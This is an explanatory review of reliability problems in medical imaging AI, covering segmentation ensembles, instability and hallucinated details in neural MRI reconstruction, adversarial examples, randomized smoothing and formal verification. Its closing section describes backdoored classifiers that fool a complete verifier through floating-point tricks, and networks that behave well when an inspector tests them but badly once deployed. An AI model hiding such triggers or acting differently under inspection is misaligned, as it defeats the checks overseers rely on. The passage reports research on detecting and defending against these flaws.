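*Uncertain but Useful* tested a different kind of pooling, using fifteen copies of FastSurfer trained from different random seeds. This takes much less computation than perturbing the arithmetic and produced a similar pattern of variation across brain regions. Each copy segmented every scan, so each person contributed up to fifteen slightly different sets of brain volumes. Three standard machine-learning programs were given these sets to learn to predict a person's age.

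Adding more copies lowered the average error for all three programs, both in a group aged 18 to 96 and in a separate group of 1,000 people aged 5 to 22. Adding plain random noise to the volumes did not help, so the benefit seems to come from how the networks disagree, perhaps because they disagree most where the boundaries in the image are unclear. The predictions were still rough, and the average error in the older group never fell below six years.

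FastSurfer was trained to imitate FreeSurfer's segmentations. If FreeSurfer consistently misplaces the edge of the hippocampus, all fifteen networks are likely to learn the same mistake, and pooling them will not remove it.

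## Image reconstruction by neural networks

An MRI scanner records measurements, and a program computes from them the image that a radiologist or FreeSurfer then analyzes. Some commercial scanners now use a neural network for this step because it can produce a clean image from a shorter scan. If the program magnifies noise or adds something that is not in the patient's body, every later step will use a faulty image.

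### Too few measurements

The usual model of a scan is

y = Ax + e

Here x is the image, written as a list of pixel brightnesses, y is the list of measurements, and e is noise. The forward operator A describes how the scanner turns an image into measurements. In MRI, A is a Fourier transform, which splits the image into waves of different widths and directions and gives the strength of each. In computed tomography (CT), A is a Radon transform, which adds up the density of the body along straight lines. Recovering x from y is called an inverse problem.

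A full MRI scan measures enough waves to determine every pixel, but the patient has to lie still throughout. A faster scan skips many of the waves. *Enhancing Hippocampal Subfield Visualization Through Deep Learning Reconstructed MRI Scans* compares two ways of scanning the hippocampus. The conventional scan took 3 minutes 51 seconds. The other scan used twice the acceleration and a neural network to reconstruct the image, and took 2 minutes 37 seconds.

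Faster scans take too few measurements to determine the image. In *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020) reconstructed knee images of 102,400 pixels from 17,178 measurements, which infinitely many images would fit exactly.

A picture with four pixels in a row shows the difficulty. Suppose the scanner measures only the total brightness and a weighted total, in which the pixels have weights 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the measurements are 5 and 15, the picture could be (0, 0, 5, 0) or (0, 2.5, 0, 2.5). The difference between the two is (0, 2.5, −5, 2.5), and both of its measurements are zero. The kernel of A is the set of images that A maps to zero. Adding any of them to x leaves y unchanged, so neither a quieter scanner nor more precise arithmetic can determine which picture is right.

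A reconstruction method therefore has to bring in an assumption about what images look like. Compressed sensing assumes that the image is sparse, meaning that a suitable description of it consists mostly of zeros. If at most one of the four pixels is bright, only (0, 0, 5, 0) fits. Real scans are not mostly black, but neighbouring pixels often have nearly the same brightness, so most of the differences between neighbours are close to zero. A method called total-variation minimisation considers all the images that match the measurements to within a noise level η, and picks the one with the smallest sum of such differences. If the true image has few jumps in brightness and A meets certain conditions, theorems guarantee that

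‖x − f(y)‖ ≤ Cη

where f(y) is the reconstruction and C is a small constant. The double bars now mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The bound covers worst-case noise as well as random noise, but it depends on the assumption. If the true picture is (0, 2.5, 0, 2.5), a method that allows only one bright pixel will get it wrong even without noise.

A neural network's assumptions come from examples. Its developers collect many images xᵢ with their measurements yᵢ and adjust the network's parameters to make the total squared error Σᵢ‖f(yᵢ) − xᵢ‖² small. They don't have to specify what a knee looks like, and the resulting network can be much faster and more accurate than compressed sensing. But a small error on the examples does not imply a bound like the one above.

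### Six networks and three tests

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2020), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, tested six networks, chosen for their strong performance and varied designs. One test looks for a worst-case perturbation. Starting from an image x with measurements y = Ax, a search program adjusts a second image r step by step to make

f(y + Ar) − f(y)

large while keeping r small. Ar is what the scanner would measure if the only thing in it were r, so adding Ar to y is the same as scanning a patient whose anatomy differs by r.

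Another test adds a small but clearly visible detail to the image, such as a playing-card symbol or the words "CAN U SEE IT", and checks whether the detail survives reconstruction. The last test gives the network more measurements than it had in training, which should improve the image. The results follow, with a dash where the main article describes no result.

| Network | Training images | Tiny perturbation | Added detail | More measurements |
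|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP | Brain MRI | Severe artefacts | Survives | Network cannot accept them |
| Deep MRI | Heart MRI | Severe artefacts | Survives | Better image |
| MRI-VN | Knee MRI | Severe artefacts | Moderately degraded | No improvement |
| Med 50 | CT scans of patients | Artefacts, but a less unstable network | – | Worse image |
| DAGAN | Brain MRI | – | Badly blurred | Worse image |
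| Ell 50 | Simulated CT of ellipses | – | Disappears | Much worse image |

With Deep MRI, the largest perturbation made the image almost unrecognisable, although the change to the input was nearly invisible. A doctor would reject such an image, so the smallest perturbation was more worrying, because it produced an artefact that could pass for anatomy. With AUTOMAP, the damage looked like ordinary scanner noise. Antun and colleagues had drawn a faint heart in the brain image, and it gradually disappeared from the reconstruction as the perturbation grew.

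It is not very surprising that Ell 50 lost the added details, since its training images contained only ellipses. But Deep MRI's training images contained no letters or card symbols either, and it reproduced them well even from 25 per cent of the measurements, when its training had used 33 per cent. Deep MRI was the best network at showing unfamiliar details, yet it was among the most sensitive to tiny perturbations. Antun and colleagues noticed that the networks they tested were usually highly unstable in one of these two tests if they were highly stable in the other.

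The test with more measurements matters in practice because some scanners let the operator choose how many measurements to skip in each scan. If a network trained on 25 per cent of the measurements gives a worse image with 35 per cent, the hospital may need a separate network for each setting, and someone will have to test each one.

A yes/no function must jump somewhere, but a reconstructed image can change gradually with the measurements, so these instabilities need another explanation. To check whether the problem itself was too ill-conditioned to solve, Antun and colleagues gave the same perturbed measurements to compressed-sensing methods. These produced good images, so the measurements still contained enough information. Compressed sensing may have weaknesses that this comparison missed, however, because Antun and colleagues had searched for perturbations that would disrupt the networks.

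It is unclear how often such a perturbation would arise by accident. Antun and colleagues added random noise, a quarter as large as r, to the smallest perturbation of Deep MRI, and the artefact remained. They infer that harmful perturbations fill a region around r, so their probability is not zero, though it could still be extremely small. In an image with 100,000 pixels, random noise as large as r typically has only about 1/300 of its length in the direction of r, so it will practically never land close to r. The risk could be higher because there may be many other harmful perturbations, and because a patient's movements or an equipment fault are not random in this sense. Antun and colleagues accept that large trials might show the artefacts to be rare, and say that their findings should not rule out the use of networks.

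### Why accuracy can cost stability

In *The troublesome kernel* (2020), Gottschling, Antun and colleagues explain the instability with an argument about the kernel. Suppose that two images x and x′ satisfy ‖x − x′‖ = 1 but their measurements differ by only 0.001, and that a method f recovers each image to within 0.1. The two reconstructions must then differ by at least 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8. The Lipschitz constant of f, the largest ratio of output change to input change, is therefore at least 0.8/0.001 = 800.

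The same reasoning works for any pair of images. If L is the Lipschitz constant,

error on x + error on x′ ≥ ‖x − x′‖ − L ‖Ax − Ax′‖

For pairs of images like the one above, a method cannot have both small errors and a small Lipschitz constant L. If a designer who wants stability requires L to be at most 10, the two errors add up to at least 0.99, so at least one of them is 0.495 or more. Even with L equal to 500, at least one error would be 0.25 or more.

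If the method recovers x′ well, and also recovers every image in a small ball around x, the same argument applies to each image in that ball. The method is then unstable across a whole region of measurements, and a tiny change to any one of them can produce a very different reconstruction.

The derivation doesn't require f to be a neural network, so it also applies to total-variation minimisation. Compressed sensing avoids the problem by being accurate only on sparse images. When A is suitable, two sparse images that differ a lot also have clearly different measurements. Networks, however, are usually trained to be accurate on every example, without any check on whether two of the examples have nearly the same measurements.

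Whether a reconstruction method is too sensitive depends on the noise in the scanner's measurements as well as on the method. With a Lipschitz constant of 800, noise that never exceeds 0.00001 changes the image by at most 0.008. A steep response is then appropriate, because the two images are distinguishable. If the noise can reach 0.001, the same steepness lets noise turn one image into the other.

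False details arise for the same reason. Let x be an image of a healthy brain and x′ an image of the same brain with a small lesion that barely affects the measurements. If a method recovers both images from exact measurements, noise can turn the measurements of x into those of x′, and the reconstruction will show a lesion that the patient does not have. The opposite noise will remove a real lesion. A stable method avoids this sudden switch, but it has to return almost the same image in both cases. Both reconstructions may show the lesion, omit it, or show it faintly.

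### Networks trained with noise

Genzel and colleagues found it odd that networks should be so unstable when stable methods exist for the same problems, and some networks even use those methods as templates. They trained more than 25 networks and searched for worst-case perturbations of a conventional method as well. For a given image x and noise limit η, the search looked for the noise e that makes

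‖f(Ax + e) − x‖

as large as possible while ‖e‖ is at most η. They ran it separately against the networks and against total-variation minimisation, so each method faced perturbations aimed at its own weaknesses. The test problems ranged from artificial signals, with 256 values and 100 measurements, through handwritten digits and simulated ellipses to the knee scans.

In every scenario, Genzel and colleagues found networks at least as robust to worst-case noise as total-variation minimisation, a conventional method. The networks also did better against medium and high levels of random noise, although with no noise, total-variation minimisation could recover the simplest signals exactly. For both kinds of method, worst-case noise did much more damage than random noise of the same size, by a similar margin.

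These results come from searching for a worst case, and the search may miss it, so each measured error is only a lower limit on the largest error the method could make. Genzel and colleagues also do not claim that every network is stable.

Under strong perturbations, total-variation minimisation gave images with flat patches and blurred details, rather like an oil painting. The networks' images stayed sharp but contained extra ellipses or, in the knee scans, tiny vessel-like structures in the fat around the joint. Genzel and colleagues then ran total-variation minimisation on measurements perturbed to mislead a network, and the same extra ellipses appeared. This showed that the perturbation had put ellipses into the data and the network had reconstructed them faithfully. That is a good defence of the network's stability, but a radiologist would probably recognise the oil-painting effect as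 a fault more easily than a sharp false vessel.

Genzel and colleagues traced some of the instability to the training data. Developers often compute an image from a complete scan, then discard most of the measurements. The remaining measurements match the image exactly, because any noise in them is also in the image. A network trained only on such matched data can learn a rule that is accurate but unstable. Researchers on inverse problems call the use of such data an "inverse crime".

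The remedy was to add fresh random noise to the measurements on every pass through the training data. To test it, Genzel and colleagues trained two copies of a network on handwritten digits, one with added noise and one without. The error of the copy trained without noise rose sharply once worst-case noise reached about 15 per cent of the size of the measurements. In simulated CT scans, a network trained without noise amplified almost invisible distortions in its input.

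The kernel argument suggests why noisy training helps. If noise makes the measurements of two images overlap, the training data will pair nearly the same y sometimes with one image and sometimes with the other. When the two are equally likely, their average minimizes the expected squared error. A network that outputs this average is somewhat less accurate on both images, but its output no longer has to switch abruptly between them.

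According to Genzel and colleagues, the networks in the earlier experiments do not seem to have been trained in a way that allowed for noise. That cannot be the whole explanation. Antun and colleagues say that AUTOMAP's training measurements included added noise, but tiny perturbations still ruined its images. The amount of noise or the design of the network probably matters as well.

The two sets of results are compatible. Antun and colleagues found instability in all six existing networks they tested, while Genzel and colleagues showed that ordinary training methods can produce networks without this weakness. A hospital buying a scanner can't tell from either experiment whether the network inside it is stable.

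The two groups also measured damage differently. Antun and colleagues looked at the images for artefacts and missing details, whereas Genzel and colleagues relied mainly on the error over the whole image, to which a small detail contributes little. For example, an image of 320 by 320 pixels might have brightness 1 everywhere except in a lesion of 5 by 5 pixels with brightness 2. If the reconstruction leaves out the lesion, the error (the square root of the summed squared pixel differences) is √25, or 5. The size of the image, calculated the same way from its pixel values, is about 320, so the relative error is only 1.6 per cent. The same error spread evenly over the image would change each pixel by about 1.6 per cent, which nobody would notice. A method's overall error can therefore be low and stable even when the method loses the detail the scan was ordered to show.

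### How large a false detail can be

*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) turned the kernel argument into limits that a computer can estimate. "Hallucination" is the common name for a realistic but false detail in a reconstruction. Calculating the limits requires a set of realistic images and a maximum noise size ε. For a given y, the feasible set contains every realistic image that could have produced y with noise smaller than ε. D is the largest distance between two images in the feasible set.

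If two feasible images x and x′ are a distance D apart, any method's worst error on y is at least D/2, because no image can be closer than D/2 to both. In the four-pixel example, the two candidates are √37.5, or about 6.1, apart. If both are realistic, every method's worst error is at least 3.06, even without noise.

D is also an upper limit on the error of some methods. If a method always returns a realistic image whose measurements agree with y to within the noise, that image is in the feasible set, so it is at most D from the true one, and no false detail can be larger than D. If the method adds a false detail d to the true image x, both Ax and A(x + d) must lie within ε of y, so their difference, Ad, can be no larger than 2ε. Checking a reconstruction against the measurements can expose a false detail that would clearly affect them, but not one close to the kernel.

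Iagaru and colleagues also give an exact condition for false details in methods that return realistic images consistent with the data. In simplified form, a method adds a false detail d to x exactly when it is accurate on x + d for the same measurements, with an error of at most half the size of d. The same y can be a noisy measurement of a healthy brain or of a brain with a lesion, so a method that reliably shows the lesion when y comes from the second brain will also show it when y comes from the first. The condition is useful because researchers can test it on known images, without knowing a new patient's true image.

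Two broad classes of method provably cannot avoid false details smaller than D/2. The first class is methods so stable that noise hardly changes their output. The second is methods that agree with the data and return either a single image or a tight cluster of images. Both results assume that the output is always realistic. They do not apply to a method that returns a blurred average, which is not realistic, or a widely spread set of possible images. Returning a spread set resembles the "undecided" answer near a threshold, and it gives the doctor less to go on but does not hide the ambiguity.

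Training with noise does not protect against false details, even if it makes a network more stable. Iagaru and colleagues trained three copies of a network to sharpen reduced images of handwritten digits. The copy trained without noise produced no false details in the first 100 test images. The copy trained with a noise level of 0.3 produced some, and the copy trained at 0.6 produced more and worse ones. No two reduced images in the collection were identical, so without noise each had only one possible original. But the closest pairs were only 0.2 to 0.4 apart, and noise of that size makes some digits indistinguishable. Measurements from real instruments always contain noise, so the copy trained without it is not necessarily the best choice for them.

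For MRI, Iagaru and colleagues used more than 16,500 brain images from fastMRI, a public collection, and simulated scans with eightfold acceleration. They looked for pairs of brains whose measurements were similar enough to be noisy versions of each other but found none, so they made their own. They cut a detail out of one image, kept only the part in the kernel, and pasted that part into another image, blending the edges. The altered image had almost the same measurements as the unaltered one.

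Researchers could add or remove blood vessels in a brain image, replace the central ventricle (a fluid-filled cavity) and add a cyst, and the results still looked realistic. U-Net, a standard network, returned nearly the same reconstruction with or without the new detail, so it would miss the cyst if the patient really had one. For a mass in another patient's brain, keeping only the part in the kernel (the part that doesn't affect the measurements) changed its appearance considerably, because the measurements did contain information about the rest.

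The same technique worked for satellite images enlarged fourfold. Iagaru and colleagues could replace intact buildings with damaged ones while barely changing the low-resolution image, so no method can tell from that image alone whether the buildings are damaged. They could not remove a group of houses this way, because the part of that change in the kernel only blurred them. A reconstruction consistent with the data would have to show a similar structure there.

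To compare the theory with actual errors, the researchers replaced the ventricle in 2,000 brain images and analysed the 1,686 pairs that met their quality checks. The larger of the network's two possible errors was usually higher than D/2 but of the same order of magnitude. Sometimes it was larger than D, which does not contradict the theorem, because they calculated D from only two images and the full feasible set must contain many more.

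That gap is the method's main practical limit. Nobody can list every realistic brain, so a computer can only estimate D from a sample, and the estimate is never too high. Half of the estimate is a sound lower limit on the worst error, provided that the images in the sample are realistic and the noise level is right. The full estimate does not rule out larger false details. For the MRI data, Iagaru and colleagues did not know the noise level either. They also combined the signals from several receiving coils into one simulated coil. A real scanner uses the coils separately and gets more information from them, so it might detect some details that disappeared in this experiment.

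People also have to decide what counts as a false detail. A numerically large change in the texture of healthy tissue may be medically irrelevant, while a change of a few pixels may be a tumour. Iagaru and colleagues measure distances only within a chosen region of the image, so a small lesion is not lost in the average, but someone has to choose the region and the size of error that matters.

### Accelerated scans in hospitals

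Deep Resolve Boost is a commercial network from Siemens Healthineers that reconstructs MRI scans from raw measurements. The company's product page, *Deep Resolve Boost*, advertises a complete knee examination in two minutes "without compromising image resolution". This claim could be true even if the image contained false details, since resolution concerns how fine the details are, not whether they exist.

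Iagaru and colleagues cite a clinical study that compared accelerated brain scans using this network with standard scans. An MRI examination consists of several series of images, called sequences, which show different properties of the tissue. Image quality in the accelerated scans was good or fair in 94.5 per cent of cases, and at least as good as in the standard scan in 95.7 per cent of sequences. Yet 84.8 per cent of the accelerated sequences contained new artefacts, commonly in the brainstem and deep grey matter, and in 27.3 per cent the artefacts were more pronounced. The boundaries of the hippocampus, brainstem and cerebellum were less clear.

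Two patients' images contained new artefacts in the temporal lobes that could have been mistaken for signs of disease. The other sequences from the same examinations, including high-resolution three-dimensional images, showed no lesions there. A radiologist who has several independent sequences can often catch a false detail by comparing them. The comparison would be less reliable if the same network had reconstructed all of the sequences from equally sparse measurements.

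The 84.8 per cent is not the proportion of scans with a false lesion, since an artefact can also be a faint band or a patch of uneven brightness that would mislead no one. The network may not have caused all the artefacts, because the accelerated scans also collected fewer measurements. The figures still show that a general rating of image quality is a poor test for false details. An image with less noise and sharper edges can get a high rating even if it contains a small false spot.

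*Deep Learning-Based Image Quality Enhancement Combining Denoising and Super-Resolution* separates the effect of the network from that of faster scanning by reconstructing the same raw data from breast scans with both a conventional method and Deep Resolve. The network significantly reduced the noise relative to the signal and made structures easier to see, while the measured contrast hardly changed. This is good evidence that the network improves the appearance of a scan that includes every measurement in the standard protocol, but weaker evidence that it can do the more difficult task of replacing skipped measurements.

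In *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality*, four neuroradiologists rated 113 pairs of sequences from 26 patients, without knowing which of each pair came from the accelerated scan. *Deep learning MRI halves time while preserving quality*, a trade-press summary, reports a 51.6 per cent reduction in scan time and comparable image quality. The shorter scan is a large benefit for patients who find it hard to lie still, since movement also spoils images. But agreement between the four readers was low, so their ratings could easily have missed a modest difference in quality, and 26 patients are too few to show how often a rare but serious false detail occurs.

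More data do not always help a commercial network, just as they did not help several of the networks that Antun and colleagues tested. In a conference poster, Velling, Brix and colleagues (2025) varied the number of times the scanner repeated each measurement to average out noise. Operators have traditionally averaged more to get a better image, but with Deep Resolve Boost, extra averaging did not improve image quality and sometimes reduced it. This is not quite the instability that Antun and colleagues found, because repeating a measurement is different from collecting new ones. Velling, Brix and colleagues advise keeping the number of averages below the acceleration factor and, to remove artefacts, measuring a wider area than the image needs.

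A reconstruction can also bias measurements without containing any false structure. Haller et al. (2025), in *The current status of AI-accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use*, warn that networks subtly change the contrast of an image, which may bias programs that measure volumes automatically. These programs use differences in brightness to find the edges of structures, so a consistent change in contrast could shift all the edges in the same direction. Switching to accelerated scans halfway through a study therefore carries the same risk as updating FreeSurfer halfway through.

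## Image classifiers and proofs of their robustness

An image classifier gives each picture a label and, like any yes/no program, has boundaries where its answer changes abruptly. If a photograph lies close to such a boundary, a change too small to see can turn a correct label into a wrong one. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example and have known since the early 2010s that a deliberate search can usually find one. Random noise of the same size almost never has this effect.

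### Many tiny changes in one direction

A linear classifier, the simplest kind, multiplies the brightness x of each pixel by a weight w and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The classifier answers yes if the score is positive and no otherwise. For a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, n is 50,176. In this example, brightness runs from 0 to 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. A change of 1/255 in every pixel, which is one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, is invisible to a person.

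Brightening the pixels with positive weights and darkening the others makes every change raise the score. The total shift is

50,176 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 1.97

If a coin toss decides whether each pixel gets brighter or darker, most of the effects cancel. The shift then has a standard deviation of

√50,176 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.0088

The worst-case shift is √n = 224 times as large as the typical random shift. To have the same effect, random changes would have to move each pixel by 224 of the 255 steps, which would wipe out the picture. The ratio grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so it would be only 56 for a 56 by 56 image.

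The same result can be described geometrically. A linear classifier's boundary is flat, and an image's distance from it is the size of the image's score divided by the length of the weight vector, which is 2.24 here. An image with a score of 1 is 0.45 from the boundary. A change of 1/255 per pixel has a length of 0.88, about twice that distance, but a random change of that length is almost entirely parallel to the boundary.

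A shift of 2 changes the answer only if the margin, the score's distance from the threshold, is less than 2. If the pixels varied independently of one another and of the weights, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the scores were centred on the threshold, the scores would have a standard deviation of 0.56. A shift of 2 towards the threshold would then flip nearly every image. If typical scores were around 50, the same shift would flip almost none.

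Many image networks alternate weighted sums with a nonlinear step called a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. As long as a perturbation doesn't push any of these sums across zero, the network's scores change exactly as a linear classifier's would. So the linear account is a reasonable guide to very small perturbations. But it doesn't explain why training produces weights that make a network so sensitive, or why a perturbation designed for one network often causes errors in another with a different design and different training data.

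### Faint features that predict well

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute adversarial examples to the data. They argue that ordinary image datasets contain patterns that predict the label very well but are brittle and make no sense to people. A network trained only to get labels right will use these patterns, which they call non-robust features, along with the ones people use.

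Here is an invented example. Photographs of malignant skin marks differ from the average photograph by a fixed pattern that makes each pixel 0.002 brighter or darker, and photographs of benign marks differ by the opposite pattern. This is half a brightness step, so nobody can see it. Each pixel also varies independently between photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1, or fifty times as much. One pixel is nearly useless for telling the two kinds apart. But averaging over all 50,176 pixels, with signs that match the pattern, cuts the standard deviation to 0.00045, and the classifier makes fewer than one mistake in 100,000. (Neighbouring pixels in real photographs vary together, so a real pattern this faint would be less reliable.)

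Changing each pixel by 1/255, or 0.0039, against the pattern moves the average from 0.002 to −0.0019, which gives the photograph of a malignant mark almost exactly the average of a benign one. The classifier is easy to mislead because it uses real information in the data. The two accounts complement each other here, since the arithmetic explains how tiny changes add up and the features explain why training gives weight to them.

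*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) summarises two experiments that support the account. In the first, networks trained only on adversarial images classified new, natural images well. This is hard to explain if the perturbations are meaningless, because the training images would seem to a person to have the wrong labels. In the second, researchers removed the non-robust features from the training images, and the resulting networks were less vulnerable but also less accurate on natural images. The account also explains why perturbations transfer between networks, since different networks can learn the same predictive patterns.

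People may be able to see these features to some extent. The same paper describes a study in which people guessed which label a computer would give to an adversarial image, and they did well above chance for most of the images tested. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also objects that if non-robust features were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. A feature can help with one labelling task in one collection of images without being much use for anything else.

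This limited usefulness is a particular worry in medicine. In the example, the faint pattern might come from the camera at the clinic that sees most of the malignant cases. The pattern would predict the label very well in that collection, but would stop predicting it when the clinic bought a new camera, even with no attacker involved.

### Medical images

Finlayson and Kohane (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, built a representative classifier for each of three clinical fields and attacked it. The attacks were highly successful on all three, whether or not the attacker had full access to the network. Finlayson and Kohane also argue that medicine has an unusual amount of money at stake. For example, if an insurer used a classifier to decide which treatments to pay for, a dishonest clinic would have a reason to alter its images.

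Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) report in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* that medical classifiers may even be easier to mislead than classifiers of everyday photographs. They were also surprised to find that simple detectors could recognise the attacks with an AUC above 98 per cent, which means that a detector had a more than 98 per cent chance of giving a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen altered image than to a randomly chosen clean one.

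This is encouraging, but an AUC of 98 per cent does not mean that the detector is right 98 per cent of the time. A detector that catches 95 per cent of altered images and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones can have an AUC of about 99 per cent. If one image in 10,000 is altered, that detector will raise about 500 false alarms for each altered image it catches. An attacker who knows about the detector can also try to evade it. Many defences of other kinds seemed to work against the attacks known at the time but failed against later ones.

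Most disturbances to a hospital classifier's input images are not attacks. Electrical noise in a scanner, for example, is close to the random case. In the linear example, independent noise with a standard deviation of five brightness steps per pixel would move the score by only about 0.04. A classifier that fails under attack can therefore still be stable under scanner noise.

The effects of repeat scans and changes of scanner are harder to predict from the arithmetic, because they alter many pixels in a coordinated way. Suppose a new scanner makes every pixel one step brighter. If half the weights are positive and half negative, the score doesn't change, but if they all have the same sign, it shifts by the full 1.97. A hospital can't find out which will happen from a random-noise test or a worst-case search. It would have to scan the same people on both machines and compare the labels, much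 as researchers tested brain-volume software on volunteers who travelled between scanners.

### Voting over noisy copies

Since classifiers cope much better with random noise than with worst-case perturbations, it is natural to ask whether one kind of robustness can be turned into the other. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that it can. Their method makes many copies of an image, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of every copy, classifies all the copies, and returns the most common label. If the classifier gives that label to a proportion p of noisy copies, and p is more than half, no perturbation shorter than

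R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result of the vote. R is the certified radius, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number that a standard Gaussian variable falls below with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is 1.16. With p = 0.9 the radius is 0.64, and with p = 0.6 it is only 0.13.

The formula is easiest to see with a flat boundary at distance d from the image. Noise pushes a copy across the boundary with probability Φ(−d/σ), as with any threshold, so the proportion that stay on the image's side is p = Φ(d/σ). Solving for d gives d = σΦ⁻¹(p), so counting the labels of noisy copies gives an estimate of the distance to the boundary.

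Real boundaries are curved and complicated, so the proof has to cover every possible shape. A perturbation δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among all classifiers that give the winning label to a proportion p of the original cloud, Cohen and colleagues looked for the one that gives it to the smallest proportion of the shifted cloud. It turns out to be a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, for which the proportion falls to

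Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

This probability is above one half whenever ‖δ‖ is less than R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other classifier does at least as well, so the guarantee requires no knowledge of how the network works. It is also the best possible guarantee from p alone, because the classifier with the flat boundary fails just beyond R.

The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 194, some 170 times the radius of 1.16. A network trained on clean images will usually fail on copies as noisy as this, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy ones. Even then, more noise means a larger possible radius but a less accurate classifier. They tested the method on 500 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories:

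| Noise σ | Correct labels | Radius | Correct and certified at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 1.0 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

The vote also takes a lot of computation. Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates a safe lower limit from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took 110 seconds on a graphics card, and accepted a 0.1 per cent chance that the reported radius was too large. The sample size also limits the radius the program can certify. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, p could still be as low as 0.99993, so with σ = 0.5 the largest certifiable radius is about 1.9.

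Getting a label without a radius is much faster. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds, but the program abstained on 12 per cent of the images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, the abstention rate fell to 1 per cent. An attacker can still push an image towards a tie and force the program to abstain, which is less harmful than a wrong label but may disrupt a service.

A certified radius of 1.16 covers the worst-case change of 1/255 per pixel in the linear example, which had length 0.88, but many ordinary changes are larger than this radius. Brightening a colour photograph by 4 per cent, which adds ten steps to every value, is a perturbation of length 15. The label will probably stay the same, but the certificate does not guarantee this. The certificate also does not show that the label is right, since a program that gives every image the same label has an infinite certified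 radius.

### What a verifier proves

Smoothing replaces the original classifier with a vote. Formal verification instead tries to prove something about the network itself. For an image x and a radius ε, the statement to be proved is

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, the network gives x′ the same label as x

A robustness proof covers infinitely many images, so testing them one by one is impossible. The proof applies only to the neighbourhood of one image, so a new patient's scan needs a new proof. Researchers summarise a network's performance by its verified accuracy, the percentage of test images that it labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds.

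Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves that a network is robust at x or finds a counterexample. MIPVerify, for example, writes the network as a set of linear equations with an on/off choice for each ReLU, and passes them to a commercial solver. The solver searches for the allowed image with the smallest margin between the correct label and its strongest rival. If that margin is positive, the network is robust at x, and if it is negative, the image is a counterexample. Complete methods are slow because even twenty ReLUs that could be either on or off give about a million combinations. According to Cohen and colleagues, by 2019 no complete method had been shown to work on networks with more than about 100,000 ReLU outputs.

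An incomplete verifier is faster because it works with rough limits, but it sometimes fails to prove a true statement. Suppose two neurons both output x, which lies between 0 and 1, and the margin is 0.5 plus the first output minus the second. The outputs cancel, so the margin is always 0.5. A verifier that tracks only each neuron's range must allow for the first output being 0 while the second is 1, so it gets a lowest possible margin of −0.5 and cannot certify the image.

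One incomplete method uses the Lipschitz constant L of the margin, and certifies the image if

margin at x > Lε

This check takes milliseconds, and researchers have now applied it to networks with billions of parameters. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports verified accuracies for networks designed to pass the check. They are 95.40 per cent at a radius of 0.3 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 35.95 per cent at a radius of 0.141 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. The CIFAR-10 network labels only 57.74 per cent of the photographs correctly even when robustness is not required, so making these networks easy to certify greatly reduces their accuracy.

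Nearly all of these proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the network that a hospital runs uses floating-point numbers, usually with 32 bits.

### When the deployed program breaks the proof

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tested whether this difference matters. They trained one network on MNIST and another on CIFAR-10, and ran each with five implementations of the same calculation, two for ordinary processors and three for graphics cards. For each network they took 32 images that MIPVerify had certified as robust, adjusted their brightness so that the verifier could only just certify them, and searched for counterexamples. In 82 of the 320 cases (2 networks × 5 implementations × 32 images), they found an image within the certified radius that the running program labelled differently.

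Every implementation failed at least a few times, and the one that used the Winograd algorithm, a fast method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82 failures. A network's guarantee can therefore hold with one graphics-card routine and fail with another.

The failure rate of 26 per cent does not apply to ordinary images, because Jia and Rinard deliberately adjusted the images to the edge of what the verifier would accept. An incomplete verifier called CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original digits but was too conservative to certify any of the adjusted ones, so it avoided certifying them wrongly. But when Jia and Rinard could design the network as well as the image, they built a network that CROWN certified wrongly.

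Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, hid a switch in a digit classifier that changed the predicted label when a faint mark appeared in the corner of the image. MIPVerify reported that 4.38 per cent of test images had an adversarial example within the allowed radius, the same figure as for the original network, when in fact all of them did. Ordinary testing would not have revealed the switch either, since none of the test digits had the mark and accuracy was still 98.11 per cent.

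The trick depended on the order of addition. The solver lost a small term that the running network kept, much as 0.1 was lost when added to 1e20, so the solver was in effect checking a different network.

Zombori and colleagues found that adding a little noise to the weights was a simple defence. Changing each weight at random by up to one part in a billion disabled the switch about half the time and left the classifier's accuracy the same. In an example where the switch still worked after the change, the verifier now detected the problem for 98.3 per cent of test images. They do not think this solves the general problem, because other numerical tricks are probably possible. Murray describes one family of tricks in which the trigger is a property of the machine, such as its order of addition or numerical precision, rather than of the image. Such a network could behave well when an inspector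 tests it but badly on a customer's computer.

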